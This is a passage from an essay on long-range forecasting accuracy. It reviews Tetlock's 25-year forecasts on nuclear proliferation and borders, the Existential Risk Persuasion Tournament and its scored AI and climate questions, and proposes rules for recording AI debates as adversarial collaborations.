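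Forecasts were also less accurate the further ahead they were made. Tetlock compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with longer ones, mostly for three to five years, and the longer ones were closer to chance. Muehlhauser had heard that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years, but he found that the drop was smaller than he had first assumed from this. Tetlock could not show what happens beyond that range, because hardly any longer forecasts had come due. He has also said there is no evidence that anyone can predict politics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits, though hardly anyone had collected such evidence at the time.

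### Forecasts of up to 25 years

In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock asked small groups for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. In 2022, he and his colleagues could finally score the answers on two subjects.

Each group judged how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, force or negotiation would change a country's boundaries. Tetlock and colleagues chose nuclear weapons and borders because change in these areas is rare, but not so rare that "never" is always a safe answer. Four of the 13 people who took part in 1988 had spent much of their careers on nuclear weapons. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 had written about nuclear weapons or their spread and nine about secession or border disputes.

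The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The no-change rule assigns every case a zero probability of change. The base-rate rule assigns every case a probability equal to the share of cases that changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Specialists | Non-specialists | Base-rate rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
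| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

In 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about half that of the base-rate rule. They gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went nuclear in that time and 9 per cent to those that did not. The non-specialists gave 52 and 13 per cent. When the specialists gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the non-specialists.

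Specialist knowledge made no difference to forecasts about borders. Both groups beat the base-rate rule at 25 years, but only by about an eighth, and they gave the changes that did happen an average probability of around 40 per cent. Their error grew about two and a half times as fast with each extra year as it did for nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that the underlying science explains the difference. Experts understand the engineering needed to build a bomb well, whereas political scientists know much less about why borders change. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues chose this comment with hindsight, but they say the specialists'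 forecasts generally followed the same pattern.

If this explanation is right, specialists' forecasts about a new technology should be most useful once the remaining work is known engineering and the people doing it have an obvious motive. Specialists should have less advantage when the technology still needs a discovery, or when the question is how society will respond to it.

### How firm the result is

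Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons, and Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups judged them. The statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate evidence, so it makes the specialists' lead look more certain than it is. However, the published averages and spreads imply that about half of the lead at 25 years came from the specialists giving lower probabilities for the many countries that never acquired the weapons. The specialists also led when Tetlock and colleagues looked only at the three countries that did.

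In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors call the specialists' success "the surprise finding". In the original article, they had warned against sweeping conclusions because they asked "easy questions in a placid period of history".

The forecasts had fixed wording, which left little room to dispute their scores. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 without calling itself a nuclear power, so a critic could argue that it already counted as one by 1993. Rescoring the forecasts on that basis did not change the five-year score for either specialists or non-specialists. Counting a disputed change to the border between China and India raised the 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17 for both groups. The people who marked Kurzweil's predictions had no agreed rules and disagreed far more.

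Most forecasters spent about an hour in total on the nuclear questions, so the specialists' lead did not come from long study of each one. This supports the suspicion that background knowledge matters more than time spent on the questions.

Luck still affects forecasters' scores when an event is rare. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the non-specialists gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73. Forecasters who give catastrophes low probabilities will score well in any period without one.

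### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's forecasters worked alone. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, organised something closer to a debate. It included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate on short-term questions in earlier tournaments (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They forecast threats from AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease, explained their reasons, and could earn money by persuading others.

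By the end, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent for the same outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the two groups disagreed most about AI and that few people changed their minds.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when any embarrassing result was far enough in the future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. The first finding could also arise without this bias, since someone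 may expect the danger to come from systems that nobody will build for decades.

The format may also have hindered persuasion. One participant recalled that replies in the written discussions often took more than a week, by which time the details had faded from memory. A reader of the results pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in these risks, so they were not a random sample of their fields even before the dropouts. The tournament is therefore a good record of what these two groups believed, but a weaker guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022.

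### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Those 38 included questions about four AI benchmarks: the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages), and the date when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports the probability that each group had given to what happened. The last column converts the ratio between the groups' probabilities into bits, as for the two sides of a debate.

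| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 bits |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, the experts would lead by 6 bits, or odds of about 64 to 1 that they were the better guide. But all four resulted from the same improvements in language models. Counted as a single event, they give the experts a lead of about 1.5 bits, or odds of roughly 3 to 1.

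Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and this time the experts' forecasts were less accurate. For 2024, the experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

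Specialists expected more progress in their own fields than outsiders did, which could explain both results. This made their forecasts more accurate than outsiders' where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. If this is the explanation, the experts' lead on AI is weaker evidence of special insight than it appears from the table.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the groups of participants were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, with the typical one scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

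Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results support using both rules as baselines in retrospective studies.

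### Accuracy and views on risk

The Institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term risk deserved more trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so the participants who best predicted actual events were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. Earlier evidence had seemed to favour the less worried, because participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave lower risks of catastrophe.

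This result does not mean that both views of AI risk are equally good. The participants most worried about AI and those least worried had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, and questions on which both sides agree cannot show which view is better, however many are asked.

More questions will come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. If he has, the experts will gain 3.2 bits. If he has not, the superforecasters will gain only 0.12 bits, so the result that both groups thought far more likely would give us almost no evidence about which of them to trust.

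The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round in which panelists forecast when AGI would arrive, how AI would affect society overall, and how fast it would progress on a benchmark from the research organisation METR. For the first time, they also updated their answers to a question from the summer of 2025. These forecasts have not yet been scored, so they cannot show which group is more accurate.

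### From bombs and benchmarks to transformative technology

None of these forecasts tests a claim that a new technology will transform society. The nuclear questions come closest in subject, but the bomb was already 43 years old in 1988, so forecasters were predicting which countries would acquire it rather than whether anyone could invent a new technology. A comparable question about AI would be which countries or companies will match an existing system.

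Tetlock and colleagues also chose events with a history of similar cases. They wanted between 5 and 25 per cent of cases to change within 25 years, and the causes of change to be at least partly known. A transformation on the scale of electricity has few precedents, so nobody can choose questions about it in that way. Forecasters' success on border changes or nuclear proliferation shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead can beat simple rules, so such forecasting is not always futile, but it gives little idea of how well people can foresee the effects of AI.

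The tournament included questions about AI, but its scored forecasts extended only about three years ahead, and the four benchmarks measured performance in tests. A forecast of a score on a mathematics test is a claim about what a technology can do. Wise found that such claims were more accurate than claims about a technology's effects, so even a perfect record on benchmarks would not show that forecasts of employment or growth are accurate.

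Tetlock and colleagues extrapolate to longer periods by fitting curves to the forecasters' scores at 5, 10 and 25 years. On these curves, the nuclear specialists forecasting a century ahead would still beat someone who always says 50 per cent. This is not much reason for confidence, because each curve has only three points and always saying 50 per cent is easy to beat.

### Recording a present debate

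People who argue about AI today can save later researchers much of the trouble this kind of study involves. Tetlock and colleagues warn that both believers and disbelievers in long-range forecasting have enough excuses to explain away almost any result. They propose adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a test together and say beforehand how much each result would change their minds. The following rules would adapt this method to a debate about technology, taking into account the faults of past records.

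1. Each side describes the other's position until the other accepts the description. Then each proposes half of the questions, choosing ones that it expects its opponents to get wrong.
2. Every question has a threshold, a closing date and a named source of data, with a second source in case the first stops publishing. If a term such as "AGI" cannot be made exact, both sides name a panel of judges now.
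3. Both sides give probabilities for several dates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a method that first asks whether an event will ever happen and then by which dates it becomes 25, 50, 75 or 99 per cent likely to have happened.
4. The scale allows very small numbers. Tetlock's forecasters could choose only multiples of 10 per cent, and 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The organiser should also ask for each small probability both as a percentage and as odds, because members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the Institute asked them for odds.
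5. If a claim depends on money, regulation or nobody heeding a warning, each side gives the probability of that condition separately. Both agree what happens to the claim if the condition fails.
6. The organiser records the forecasts of a no-change rule, a trend and a group of educated outsiders on the same day.
7. Participants write down their reasons, their experience in the field, the time they spent and any stake they have in the outcome. They may revise a forecast later, but the old version stays in the record, as do the forecasts of people who drop out.
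8. An institution that is likely to last keeps the file, and someone sets aside money to pay for the scoring.

Suppose an enthusiast writes that AI will transform the economy within ten years and a sceptic disagrees. They could agree on the question "Will world output, after inflation, grow by at least 10 per cent in any calendar year from 2027 to 2036, according to World Bank figures available at the end of 2037?" If the enthusiast gives this a 20 per cent chance and the sceptic 1 per cent, such growth would favour the enthusiast by 4.3 bits, but its absence would favour the sceptic by only 0.3. They therefore also need questions about more ordinary outcomes on which they disagree. For example, the enthusiast might give a 60 per cent chance that American output per hour will grow by more than 3 per cent a year on average from 2027 to 2030, and the sceptic 20 per cent. The result would favour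 the enthusiast by 1.6 bits or the sceptic by 1 bit, and they would know it by 2031.
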